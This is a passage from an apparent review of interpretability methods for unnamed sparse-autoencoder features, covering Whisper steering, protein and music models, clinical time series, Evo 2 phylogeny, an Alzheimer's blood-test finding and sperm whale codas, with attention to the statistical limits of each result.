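| False detections, FSD50K (sound events) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| False detections, WHAM (noise) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Word errors, LibriSpeech | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

With moderate steering, the average rate of false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while word errors rose only slightly. The team chose the features using FSD50K, so the improvement on the other two collections shows that the method didn't just exploit quirks of one dataset. But they chose the settings using results from all three collections, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

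The table includes a control that is missing for Chronos, in which the autoencoder is inserted without steering. This alone lowered the average false detection rate from 0.37 to 0.30, about a quarter of the whole improvement. On WHAM, it accounted for nearly 40% of the improvement. The team has no explanation for this effect and says it needs further study. Compared with the unsteered autoencoder, steering reduced false detections by about 63%.

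The experiment gives little evidence about single features. When the team steered with only the ten most predictive features at the same strength, the average rate was still about 0.27. Successful steering also doesn't show that the features are concepts. For comparison, the team steered with the difference between Whisper's average activity when it was wrong and when it was right. This single direction didn't come from a dictionary, yet it cut false detections by about 39%.

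### Comparing unnamed features across runs, models and brains

To reveal something about speech recognition in general, the 100 features should have counterparts in other dictionaries and models. *AudioSAE* looks for these by comparing when features are active. For two features, it divides the number of moments when both are active by the number when at least one is. A ratio above 0.5 counts as a match.

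The team compared two autoencoders trained with different seeds on HuBERT, another speech model. On speech, the number of matched features rose from 419 of 6,144 in the first layer to 4,295 in the tenth, then fell to 3,164 in the last. The headline figure of over 50% therefore applies to late layers. It also depends on the recordings, since only 1,826 features in the last layer matched on sound events. The team did not report the same comparison for Whisper.

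Only 50 to 180 features per layer (at most 3%) matched between HuBERT and Whisper on speech, and at most 44 matched on music. The team suggests this is because the models have different training data and training objectives. HuBERT learns by filling in hidden stretches of audio, while Whisper learns from recordings paired with text.

Feature splitting could also lower the count, as it can for database matches, so the models may share more features than were counted. But if a useful unnamed feature in Whisper has no counterpart in HuBERT, it doesn't help us choose which HuBERT feature to change.

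The team also compared features with brain activity, again without labels. They used recordings of electrical activity (EEG) from 19 people who each listened to 15 minutes of audiobooks. For each feature, they modelled the signal from one electrode as a sum of the feature's recent activity:

$$r(t) = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\, s(t - \tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $r$ is the brain signal, $s$ is the feature's activity, $w(\tau)$ is the weight for a delay of $\tau$, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. If $w(\tau)$ differs reliably from zero, the brain signal tends to follow the feature after that delay.

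Of 1,000 randomly chosen features from each model, about 1% of Whisper's and 1.5% of HuBERT's were significantly related to the signal after correction for the number of tests. Many of these 25 or so features were active on particular vowels. Vowels are usually louder than consonants, and the team describes no control for loudness, so some of these features may just track volume. The features with no significant relation to the signal could still relate to brain activity that one electrode and a linear model can't pick up.

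### Steering proteins

In the Whisper experiment, the researchers knew which output they wanted to change. Protein steering has so far depended on knowing this too.

In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) tried to make the smallest ESM-2 model produce zinc fingers, small protein structures held together by a zinc ion. They chose features that were active on most annotated zinc fingers. Starting from a random sequence, they strengthened a feature, had the model generate new amino acids at every position, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the sequence in which the feature was most active.

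They avoided the reconstruction problem by adding back what the autoencoder had missed:

$$x^* = \hat{x}^* + (x - \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}^*$ is the reconstruction with the changed feature. If nobody changes the feature, $\hat{x}^* = \hat{x}$ and the model receives exactly its original activity. Any change in the output must then come from the steering.

They produced 180 sequences in each condition, varying the length and steering strength. When they strengthened two features together, a detection tool found zinc-finger patterns in 24 sequences. It found them in three sequences when they strengthened one feature, and in none without steering or with random features. The result for two features is hard to attribute to chance, but the result for one is weaker. If three matches were divided at random between two groups of 180, all three would fall in the steered group one time in eight. Testing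 features one at a time could therefore miss those that work mainly in combination.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes steering ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from ESM-2's activity. The researchers weakened one feature that correlated with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, while still giving ESMFold the correct amino acid sequence for myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The predicted surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%, which makes sense because water-avoiding residues usually sit inside a protein. Of four random features, three had no effect on the exposed surface and the fourth changed it by about half a percent.

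Pushing the feature the other way made the model's proposed amino acids steadily more hydrophobic, as expected. But the exposed surface hardly changed at first, then grew by 16% at the strongest setting. If the feature simply controlled exposure, the surface should have shrunk. Myoglobin may already be about as compact as it can be, and a strong push in either direction may loosen the predicted structure.

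In both experiments, researchers needed a name or a measurement to detect success, because someone had to decide to run a zinc-finger detector or calculate the exposed surface. With an unlabelled feature, they could generate the same 180 sequences and see that they had changed, but they might not know which of the many differences mattered.

### Side effects that nobody measures

It is also hard to know where changing an unnamed feature could do harm. *AudioSAE* reports that tripling the steering strength eliminated false detections but made Whisper get 98.4% of words wrong. It also reports that steering barely changed Whisper's estimate of whether recordings of speech contained speech, so the team relied on word errors. They could have missed the damage if they had checked only that estimate.

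The choice of features also mattered. When the team used Musan instead of FSD50K to pick the 100 features, steering at triple strength still reduced false detections to between 1% and 4%, but word errors were 13.9%. Two interventions with nearly the same effect on the target can therefore have very different side effects.

Even the small rise in word errors with moderate steering, from 5.1% to 5.5%, could be serious, depending on how the errors are distributed. Whisper might make slightly more mistakes in every recording, or it might lose every word in about one recording in 250 and do as well as before on the rest. If the affected recordings had something in common, such as a faint voice, Whisper could fail completely for some speakers with little change in the average. The team tested only clean, read English, so they would not have seen a failure on whispered, distant or accented speech.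 There is no evidence that this happened, but features that predict false detections could plausibly also help Whisper to recognise faint speech.

A good label would suggest what to test before changing a feature. If researchers knew that a feature responded to quiet voices, they would test quiet voices before suppressing it. But a label that is too narrow can give false reassurance. The ESMFold researchers knew that their feature correlated with hydrophobicity, but they measured mainly exposed surface and acknowledge that they did not explore other structural properties. A steered protein might have the desired surface but a distorted binding site.

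Researchers can check the effects of changing a feature without having a label for it. They can run the original and changed models on a large, varied set of inputs and examine the cases where the outputs differ most, rather than relying on an average. They can also examine inputs on which the feature is normally active, since this is where an ablation has its direct effect. Steering requires a wider search because it can activate a feature on inputs where it is normally inactive, producing combinations of activity that never occurred in training. In speech recognition, a person can then compare the transcript with the recording, but for a protein, someone has to decide which properties to compute, and a harmful change in any other property will go unnoticed.

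## Describing features by measurements and relations instead of names

Researchers can describe a feature precisely even when nobody has a word for the pattern it responds to. They can examine how its activity varies with a measurable property, which inputs and times it depends on, or how it relates to other features. Silberg and colleagues did this for proteins by checking whether a feature picks out regions of similar shape.

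### Pitch, loudness and one number for timbre

Music generators often work on compressed audio, which a separate network produces and later turns back into sound. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed audio from three such networks. They measured the pitch, loudness and spectral centroid (a rough measure of brightness) of the sound at each moment. They sorted pitch into 66 classes, one per note, and divided loudness and the centroid each into 20 equal steps.

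For each property, a probe predicts the class from the features. If $f$ is the list of feature activities, the probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wf + b)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the scores are linear, feature $j$ adds exactly $W_{kj} f_j$ to the score of class $k$, and its weights across all the classes serve as its description. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 for middle C, 1.5 for the C an octave higher, and zero for every other note. When its activity is 3, it adds 6.0 and 4.5 to the scores of those two notes. The label "the note C" would leave out which octaves count and by how much.

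The probes identified the pitch correctly 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the autoencoder. For loudness, accuracy was 56% to 63% with EnCodec and 17% to 49% with the other two autoencoders. For the centroid, it was 17% to 46%. Random guesses would be right 1.5% of the time for pitch and 5% for loudness and the centroid. The loudness and centroid figures slightly understate how well the probes did, since an error of one step counts as much as an error of ten.

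Paek and colleagues also used the weights to alter sounds, adding a note's weights to the feature activities to push a sound towards that note. In their published example, a passage of four-part harmony, stronger pushes changed the chosen property and left the others mostly unchanged. They also tracked pitch, brightness and loudness while the music generator DiffRhythm turned noise into a song in 32 steps. Pitch settled around step 21 and brightness later, while loudness was still changing at the end. But the loudness probe for DiffRhythm was wrong more than half the time, which may partly explain why loudness appeared to settle so late.

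Timbre suffers most from this treatment. It covers nearly everything that distinguishes two sounds of the same pitch and loudness, and the spectral centroid reduces it to an average frequency. If the sound contains frequencies $\nu_k$ with strengths $a_k$, the centroid is

$$C = \frac{\sum_k \nu_k a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

A pure tone at 1,000 hertz and an equal mixture of tones at 500 and 1,500 hertz both have a centroid of 1,000 hertz, but they sound quite different. The centroid at one moment also doesn't show how a note begins and fades, or whether it wavers. For the MusicGen feature that Singh and colleagues called "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres", these measurements would give a range of notes and a brightness, but they wouldn't capture the oscillation or the bell-like sound.

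Paek and colleagues call the centroid a "simplified proxy" and leave rhythm, harmony and instruments for later work. Their pitch probe can also identify only one note at a time, although four-part chorales made up over a third of the audio and drums about a quarter. A feature with no weight on any of the 106 classes remains unexplained. The imaginary feature for an instrument that plays slightly behind the beat would be one of these. A measurement of the delay in milliseconds would describe it perfectly, but someone would have to think of making that measurement.

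### Features with built-in variables and time windows

Researchers can also restrict what a feature may respond to, so that they know part of its description before looking at examples. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* does this for five models that read 48 hours of intensive-care records and predict whether a patient will die in hospital, return within 30 days or stay for more than a week. The records contain up to 135 irregularly measured variables, so the top examples of an ordinary feature would be whole patient histories, with no indication of which part to examine.

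Each of the 1,280 features in the new autoencoder has fixed weights on three variables, which it uses to rebuild the model's activity. It also has up to four time windows, which a small network places separately for each patient. A window with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ multiplies the feature's activity at hour $t$ by

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A window centred at hour 24 with a width of 3 hours keeps all the activity at hour 24, 61% at hour 27 and 1% at hour 33.

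In one patient's record, a feature for urea and creatinine (waste products that the kidneys remove) was active around hour 20. A second feature, which combined them with urine volume, was active around hour 33, and a third, which included two coma scores, was active around hour 46. A doctor can look up those values at those times without knowing the features' names.

However, the description is less complete than it looks. A feature takes input from five variables but uses only three for reconstruction, and the model has already mixed information between variables before the feature receives it. One feature for stable blood pressure gave weight to a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients. Another combined two signs of acidic blood with a type of insulin. That link may come from diabetic patients, or it may be a coincidence in the data.

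To test whether the features matter to the predictions, the researchers trained a selector to pick the important windows. They replaced the measurements it ranked highest with the same patient's nearest other values and recorded how far the prediction moved. On four of the five models, replacing the selector's choices moved predictions further than replacing those of any rival method, with scores of 0.043 to 0.097 against 0.037 to 0.063 for the best rivals. On the fifth, STraTS, the selector scored 0.016 against 0.071, apparently because STraTS blurs the differences between variables.

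The new method's lead depends on what replaces the measurements. It came first on two models when the researchers deleted the measurements instead, and on one model, by 0.001, when they substituted each variable's typical value.

The built-in structure also contributes less to these scores than one might expect. For one model, removing the time windows lowered the score only from 0.149 to 0.145. Letting each feature use any number of variables lowered it to 0.061, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 0.155 once the researchers adapted the selector and gave it information about the variables. They conclude that the structure mainly makes the features readable. The ordinary autoencoder's ten most important features were active in every patient, and their labels described the same patient as both having stable vital signs and needing drugs for low blood pressure. The researchers call such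 labels "unfalsifiable" because nothing ties the features to particular variables or times.

The structured features also have labels, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from each feature's variables, time windows, link to mortality and example patients. Four experienced clinicians rated 30 labels from 1 to 5, and each clinician's average rating was between 4.07 and 4.40. They saw much of the evidence Claude had used, so their ratings show that the labels seemed reasonable, but not that they would have recognised the concepts unaided. Agreement between the clinicians was only fair. Six labels got a 1 or 2 from at least one clinician, often because the label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, that the feature's three variables could not distinguish from other kinds of shock. Checking labels against the variables can help catch those that are too specific.

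Words also account for much of the method's apparent advantage in explaining individual predictions. GPT-4o judged whether explanations based on the features or on a list of important measurements better identified clinical concepts. It preferred the features 33 to 15 when they had labels, but only 24 to 23 when they didn't. When a language model first summarised the list of measurements for each patient, GPT-4o preferred the list 39 to 11. It may simply have preferred fluent summaries.

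The researchers also supplied some of the structure by sorting the variables into ten groups, mostly by organ system, and adding a training penalty for features that mix groups. With the penalty, 91.9% of features had at least two variables from the same group, compared with 36.9% without it. Removing the penalty also raised the score in the replacement test from 0.149 to 0.184. The model's own groupings may mix organ systems more than those in the published dictionary do, and the penalty would discourage features that represent illness patterns doctors have never isolated.

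### Naming twelve features at once

Some features are easier to describe together than separately. Raising every note of a C major chord by one semitone (the next key on the piano) gives a C♯ major chord. Another semitone gives D major, and after twelve steps the chord is C major again, an octave higher. A music model that has a feature for one major chord might therefore have a family of twelve features, one for each major chord.

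Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, look for such families in two models, MuQ and MusicFM. They give the model each recording at three pitches, a semitone apart, and train one autoencoder on each version. The autoencoders have separate weights but must use the same feature numbers at every moment. The method scores each feature number by its highest activity across the three versions, after adjusting for scale, and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring numbers. So when feature 7 in one autoencoder learns from a chord, feature 7 in the next learns from the same chord a semitone higher.

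Suppose feature 7 in the middle autoencoder responds to C major. Feature 7 in the higher autoencoder should then respond to C♯ major. But the middle autoencoder has also heard C♯ major chords in other recordings and may have its own feature for them, say number 52. Both autoencoders describe the activity of the same music model, so these two features should have similar directions. That makes feature 52 the successor of feature 7. In general, the successor of feature $i$ is the feature $j$ with the highest value of

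$$v(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(w_i^{+}, w_j) + \cos(w_i, w_j^{-})\right]$$

where $w$ is a feature's direction in the middle autoencoder, and $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are its directions in the higher and lower ones. If neither cosine reaches a threshold, the feature has no successor.

Repeating the step from feature 52 leads to a feature for D major, then D♯ major, and so on up to B major, whose successor is feature 7. The features form a ring:

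$$\mathrm{C} \to \mathrm{C}\sharp \to \mathrm{D} \to \mathrm{D}\sharp \to \mathrm{E} \to \mathrm{F} \to \mathrm{F}\sharp \to \mathrm{G} \to \mathrm{G}\sharp \to \mathrm{A} \to \mathrm{A}\sharp \to \mathrm{B} \to \mathrm{C}$$

Nobody has used a chord label so far. If a listener recognises feature 7 as C major, the other features can be named by counting around the ring, so the feature seven steps further on must be G major. A mistake about feature 7 would make all twelve names wrong, but listening to a second feature would probably expose it.

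Both music models contained rings for major and minor chords. Lin and Xia tested the MuQ rings on 810 Chinese pop songs, with the times of the chord changes given. The rings identified the root of the chord (the note it is named after) 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a probe trained on labelled chords. The rings scored 79.0% and the probe 81.5% when they also had to identify the chord as major or minor.

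The procedure also found long chains, one of which follows the melody. It found some features that are their own successors, and these should respond to something that doesn't change with pitch, such as an instrument or a rhythm.

### A ring for the fourth degree of the key

MuQ also had a ring of twelve features that nobody was looking for. In a song in B♭ major, one of these features was active when the chord's root was E♭, and the whole ring was inactive otherwise. E♭ is the subdominant, or fourth note, of the B♭ major scale. In other major keys, the ring was likewise active when the chord's root was the fourth note of the scale. Its activity therefore depends on the chord's role in the key, whereas an ordinary feature for E♭ major chords would be active on those chords in any key.

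In minor keys, the ring tended to follow the relative major, the major key that uses the same notes. For a song in A minor, whose relative major is C major, it would mark F, the fourth note of C major, rather than D, the fourth note of A minor. Music theory has words for this, but someone choosing what to probe for would more likely start with the tonic, the home note of the key.

Lin and Xia found no ring for the tonic or for the fifth note. Probes trained on labelled music could detect both, though less well than they detected the fourth note, the subdominant. Lin and Xia's explanation is that the model has no separate concept of the tonic, and that the probe detects it from other information, such as the chords. In support, they show that a simple rule, which adds up the activity of the chord features, found the exact key for 64% of a collection of 5,434 recordings. Using the subdominant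 ring gave 57% on an easier version of the task, in which a minor key and its relative major counted as the same. But an autoencoder can miss features that a model has, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data, so the missing ring is only weak evidence that MuQ has no concept of the tonic.

The ring seemed to reveal the key only when a subdominant chord sounded, so it would also be too strong to say that the ring represents the key. People can often recognise a key from a scale alone, but Lin and Xia found no sign that MuQ did so when they played it scales.

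MusicFM had no such ring with the same recordings and method, which suggests that the ring reflects something MuQ has learned. The strict procedure doesn't find every ring in every run, but a looser version that keeps up to ten links per feature found all three families in each of four runs with different seeds. Labels also had a small indirect role, because the researchers chose when to stop training by checking how well the features matched a chord probe, which may have favoured the chord rings.

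Even for a family that nobody can name, the ring would show that twelve unlabelled features are one pattern at twelve pitches, leaving one thing to explain instead of twelve. The looser search produced many small groups of three or four linked features that Lin and Xia have not yet explained.

### Distances between species in Evo 2

Besides steps in a ring, relations between features can be links in a graph, which researchers have drawn for the concepts of a chess program, or distances. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses distances to study how Evo 2, a genome model, arranges more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers gave the model random stretches of each species' DNA and averaged its activity in one layer. Choosing the stretches at random kept two species from looking alike merely because both samples came from the same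 gene. The researchers compared the model's arrangement with a published evolutionary tree, in which the distance between two species reflects how many mutations separate them in 120 genes.

The species lay on a curved surface. The distance between two species along this surface, measured in short hops from neighbour to neighbour, rose with their evolutionary distance. The main exceptions involved the Mycoplasmatales, bacteria with very small genomes and no cell walls.

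The researchers then looked for a flat version of the same arrangement. They fitted a linear map from a species' average activity $x$ to ten numbers $z$, and predicted the evolutionary distance between two species from the angle between their lists:

$$z = W(x - b) \qquad\qquad \hat{d}_{12} = \beta \arccos\big(\cos(z_1, z_2)\big)$$

Two species at an angle of 60° should therefore be twice as far apart in evolution as two at 30°. The predicted and real distances correlated at 0.98, and the ten numbers captured about 70% of the variation in the averages. The description consists of the distances, so nobody has to interpret the ten numbers individually. The map could estimate how closely an unclassified bacterium is related to each known species.

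The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each average consists of 4,096 numbers, more than there are species, so a linear map can put the species it was fitted on almost anywhere. A better test leaves out whole branches of the tree while fitting the map. The correlation for the species in those branches was still about 0.9.

It is less clear whether Evo 2 represents ancestry itself. Species differ in how often they use particular short combinations of DNA bases, and related species tend to have similar frequencies. Goodfire could predict positions in the ten-number space from the frequencies of combinations of up to four bases, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent these frequencies, which happen to follow ancestry fairly closely. Fitting the same map to the frequencies themselves would show how much the model adds, but Goodfire does not report this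 comparison.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat the work, found the same general pattern but much weaker correlations. With 2,458 species, the correlation was 0.38 for distances along the surface (0.78 in the original) and 0.50 for the ten-number map (0.98 in the original). The team had four and a half days and had to guess some details that the original leaves out. They suspect that their species, which came from three data files, covered the tree unevenly. The 0.50 was also measured on the species used to fit the map, which was flexible enough to fit them much better, so the low figure may be due as much to how the team trained the map as to Evo 2.

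### What people have to supply

Each of these descriptions starts from something a person chose, whether the acoustic properties, the variables and organ systems, the semitone or the evolutionary tree. That choice limits what can turn up, though it doesn't fully determine the result, as the subdominant ring shows. Lin and Xia acknowledge that their rings may have twelve members partly because they shifted the music by a twelfth of an octave, and that their data are mostly Western music. Their method also cannot organise rhythms, which stay the same at every pitch.

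They suggest applying the same idea wherever researchers know a suitable transformation. In genomes, one candidate is reading the opposite DNA strand, but doing this twice restores the original sequence, so it could only link features in pairs. For proteins, there is no obvious equivalent of a semitone shift that would turn one kind of binding site into the next.

Goodfire wants to find curved arrangements like the one in Evo 2 without a phylogenetic tree to guide the search. It reports that its analysis took a lot of manual work and that sparse autoencoders capture such arrangements poorly. If a model organises its features by a transformation that no one has thought to try, the features will look separate and unlabelled.

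## Testing unnamed features against new observations

A feature that nobody can name may still respond to something that people can measure. For example, neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, using cues that eye doctors did not know about. The networks' accuracy shows that the photographs contain such cues but does not identify them. To identify one, researchers have to look inside the network for a hint and turn it into a property they can measure without the network, such as the total length of the blood vessels. They can then compare this property between men and women in photographs that played no part in the search.

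The same steps can turn any unnamed feature into a finding. People form a hypothesis from the feature, define a measurable property, and test the hypothesis on independent data. If the data confirm the hypothesis, the finding no longer depends on the feature.

### Searching for concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to working with known ones. When researchers start with a concept, simpler methods often work better. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on features did no better than those trained directly on the language model's activity. In another comparison, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting steered the model better. This makes sense, because an autoencoder's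 reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activity.

But researchers can't use a classifier for basketball players to find a concept that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues describe a project to find concepts that predict how many readers engage with a news headline. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis that headlines containing the labeled concept get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including prompting a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

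Once researchers have a label, they can mark every headline that fits it and ignore the feature. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines give instructions, and the feature is active on only 400 of those. The feature would be a poor detector of instructions, but good enough to hint at the label. Researchers can then compare all 1,000 headlines with the other 9,000.

An "unknown" concept here is one the researcher could not have specified as the answer, though people may know it well. Peng and colleagues give the example of surprise, a familiar concept that a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. Most concepts discovered this way would therefore lie inside H, the set of human concepts, and only their connection to the outcome would be new.

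Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering a language model, involve known concepts, so a tool for finding unknown ones deserves less attention. Others may doubt that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains autoencoders' mixed results, since they have recently done well on some tasks with known concepts. Peng and colleagues accept that more such successes are possible, and claim only that the existing failures are no reason to give up on using autoencoders for discovery.

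Two further problems matter more for features without names. Researchers can only use an autoencoder to find concepts in its dictionary, and tests by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data suggest that the dictionary may miss most of the rare ones. The headline check also needs a description that someone can apply to new examples, so a feature that nobody can describe would drop out at the labelling step unless researchers can replace the description with a measurement.

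Searching thousands of features produces some matches by chance, as searching a database does, so the data that suggested a hypothesis can't confirm it.

### What counts as confirmation

Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, review models that predict gene activity from a DNA sequence. They point out that the evidence for what a feature means is usually indirect. For example, a feature may overlap with known annotations, or its activity may rise and fall with a laboratory measurement.

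A virtual experiment is more direct. Researchers delete a short pattern from the input, and if the predicted gene activity falls, the pattern is necessary for the prediction. They can also insert the pattern into many random sequences, and if the prediction rises on average, the pattern is sufficient. Both tests only show how the model behaves. The model may be wrong about a sequence with a deletion, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Nagai and colleagues warn that an interpretation can then mislead even if the interpretability method worked perfectly.

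Testing the model on natural DNA outside its training data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because similar sequences occur on different chromosomes. The review recommends experiments that change DNA and measure the response. One type measures the activity of thousands of designed sequences at once, and another switches off stretches of DNA in living cells. These experiments are expensive and can examine only a small part of the genome in detail.

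By this standard, Adams and colleagues have hypotheses but no confirmed findings. They trained linear probes on features of the protein model ESM-2 to predict thermostability (how well a protein withstands heat) and where in the cell a protein ends up. Features with large weights in a probe are candidates for further study. Some corresponded to parts of the sequence that biologists already knew to affect the predicted property. Others had no known function, and Adams and colleagues suggest they may play a role in unknown mechanisms.

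The familiar features make the method more credible, but they don't confirm each unfamiliar one. Adams and colleagues found that ESM-2 uses some features that are specific to one protein family. If most members of a family come from microbes in hot springs, a feature for that family will predict thermostability even if the residues it picks out do nothing to stabilise the protein. A laboratory could test this by replacing those residues and measuring the temperature at which the protein unfolds. The familiar features revealed no new concept, and it is too early to say whether the unfamiliar ones do.

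### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A study of a blood test for Alzheimer's disease used Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters from Prima Mente. Pleiades processes loose fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with their methylation, the small chemical tags that help to control genes. The Prima Mente team trained a classifier on the model's activity to recognise the disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

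Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a search for the signal behind the classifier's predictions. Probes could easily read both methylation and fragment length from the model's activity. A sparse autoencoder showed that the classifier relied on fragment length. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

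Next, they built a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. With only 81 people, some of these would separate patients from controls by luck, so they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measures chosen at least 90 times. This removes unstable choices, but the remaining measures could still reflect a pattern found only in those 81 people, so the result depends on the independent test.

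That test used 25 people from another study, who differed from the original group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient gets a higher score than a random control:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{patient}} > s_{\text{control}})$$

Guessing would score about 0.5. If 12 of the 25 were patients, for instance, there would be $12 \times 13 = 156$ pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly.

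| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Share of fragments from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease, since its interval lies above 0.5. But the interval ranges from barely useful to excellent performance. It also overlaps widely with the other two, so the test only weakly supports the claim that fragment length generalises better than methylation.

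The researchers also tried the combined classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. They take this as a sign that the classifier does not simply detect any disease of the nervous system. But it would also score about 0.5 if it didn't work on blood collected and processed elsewhere. Including Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would help distinguish the two explanations.

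On its page *Life Sciences*, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Goodfire is more cautious in the limitations section of its report, where it mentions the small sample and acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease. The test supports the claim that a few measures of fragment length helped to identify patients in a second, small group. Larger studies are under way.

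Biologists already knew that fragment lengths reflect how DNA wraps around proteins in the cell, and cancer researchers use them for early detection. The features pointed to a new use for this familiar measurement. Even a network with random weights might have a feature for fragment length, since length is a simple property of the input. That would weaken a claim about what Pleiades has learned without affecting the claim about patients.

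### From a generated whale call to a real one

Sperm whales communicate with codas, short series of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists have traditionally classified codas by the number of clicks and the time between them. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2023) used a generative model to look for other properties that might matter.

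The training data were 2,209 codas of the five most common types, recorded off the Caribbean island of Dominica. One network generates audio from 95 random numbers and a five-bit code, and a second is trained to distinguish that audio from real codas. A third is trained to recover the five bits from the audio alone, so the generator does best if each bit has an audible effect. Nobody specifies what that effect should be, so each bit is an unlabelled feature.

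To find out what a bit does, Beguš and colleagues set it to values far outside the range used in training, up to 12.5 instead of 1. They did this for 2,500 sets of random numbers and measured the generated codas. If $Y_i(t)$ is a measurement, such as the number of clicks, for set $i$ when the bit has the value $t$, the average effect compared with a baseline $t'$ is

$$\text{effect}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \big(Y_i(t) - Y_i(t')\big), \qquad N = 2500$$

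One bit mainly controlled the number of clicks and the regularity of their timing, which biologists already considered important. Another controlled the average frequency of the clicks. When this bit was set above its training range, each increase of 1 raised the average by about 129 hertz, while the other four bits changed it by between −15 and +11 hertz. A third bit affected how much the frequency varied from click to click. The usual classification of codas had not used frequency.

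All of this was about artificial codas. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025) then examined 1,375 real codas from whales wearing recording tags. The team removed the silence between clicks, which made differences in sound easier to see and hear. Some codas, which they called a-codas, had one strong frequency peak below 10,000 hertz, at about 5,780 hertz on average. Others, which they called i-codas, had two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 hertz. They also found codas in which the peak rises or falls from click to click, and called these diphthongs.

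The model had pointed only to average frequency, a measure much like the spectral centroid of music, which can't distinguish one peak from two. If both peaks of an i-coda were equally strong, the average would be 5,168 hertz, about 600 hertz below that of an a-coda. The feature helped people decide where to look, and they found the more specific pattern by examining recordings.

By the team's automatic count, all the clicks had the same number of peaks in 78% of the codas. About 35% of the codas labelled by hand were i-codas. If each click in a five-click coda independently had a 35% chance of having two peaks, only about 12% of codas would be uniform. The pattern is therefore not random noise that affects each click separately. But anything that stays the same for a second or two, such as the whale's depth or how excited it is, could also produce uniform codas.

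### Echoes, arousal or vowels

The team tested several such explanations. The peak's frequency did not correlate with the whale's heading or roll, but it had a correlation of 0.59 with depth. The team points out that both types of coda occur at various depths, and that one whale produced a falling pattern and then a rising one during the same dive. Depth may therefore contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation.

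Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reports stronger criticism. Luke Rendell, a marine biologist who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, notes that each click consists of several sounds in quick succession, which can create ripples in a recording that look like the new pattern. In the simplest case, a sound overlaps with an echo that has relative strength $a$ and a delay of $\tau$. The strength of each frequency $\nu$ is then multiplied by

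$$1 + a^2 + 2a\cos(2\pi \nu \tau)$$

which has peaks $1/\tau$ apart. The two peaks of an i-coda are 2,822 hertz apart, so they would need an echo about 0.35 milliseconds late. In water, that is a detour of about half a metre, which is much shorter than a sperm whale's head.

The pattern could therefore be an echo, but the echo need not come from the recording. Once, two whales wore tags at the same time, and the tag on the silent whale recorded almost the same frequencies as the tag on the whale making the clicks. This suggests that the tag's position doesn't cause the pattern, but it doesn't count against an echo inside the whale's head. Beguš also told Science News that, in then-unpublished work, the team had found the pattern in recordings other laboratories made with different equipment.

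In an outside re-analysis, the post *How articulate are the whales*, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same in more than half of the peak-detection settings tried, although the re-analysis was meant to show that the two types depend on those settings. It still argues that the second peak comes from interference and that whales can't control it, because no known muscle could reshape a sound within 5 milliseconds. Commenters replied that a whale would only have to change the shape of its air passages between clicks, when it has much more time, and that whales might control the interference itself.

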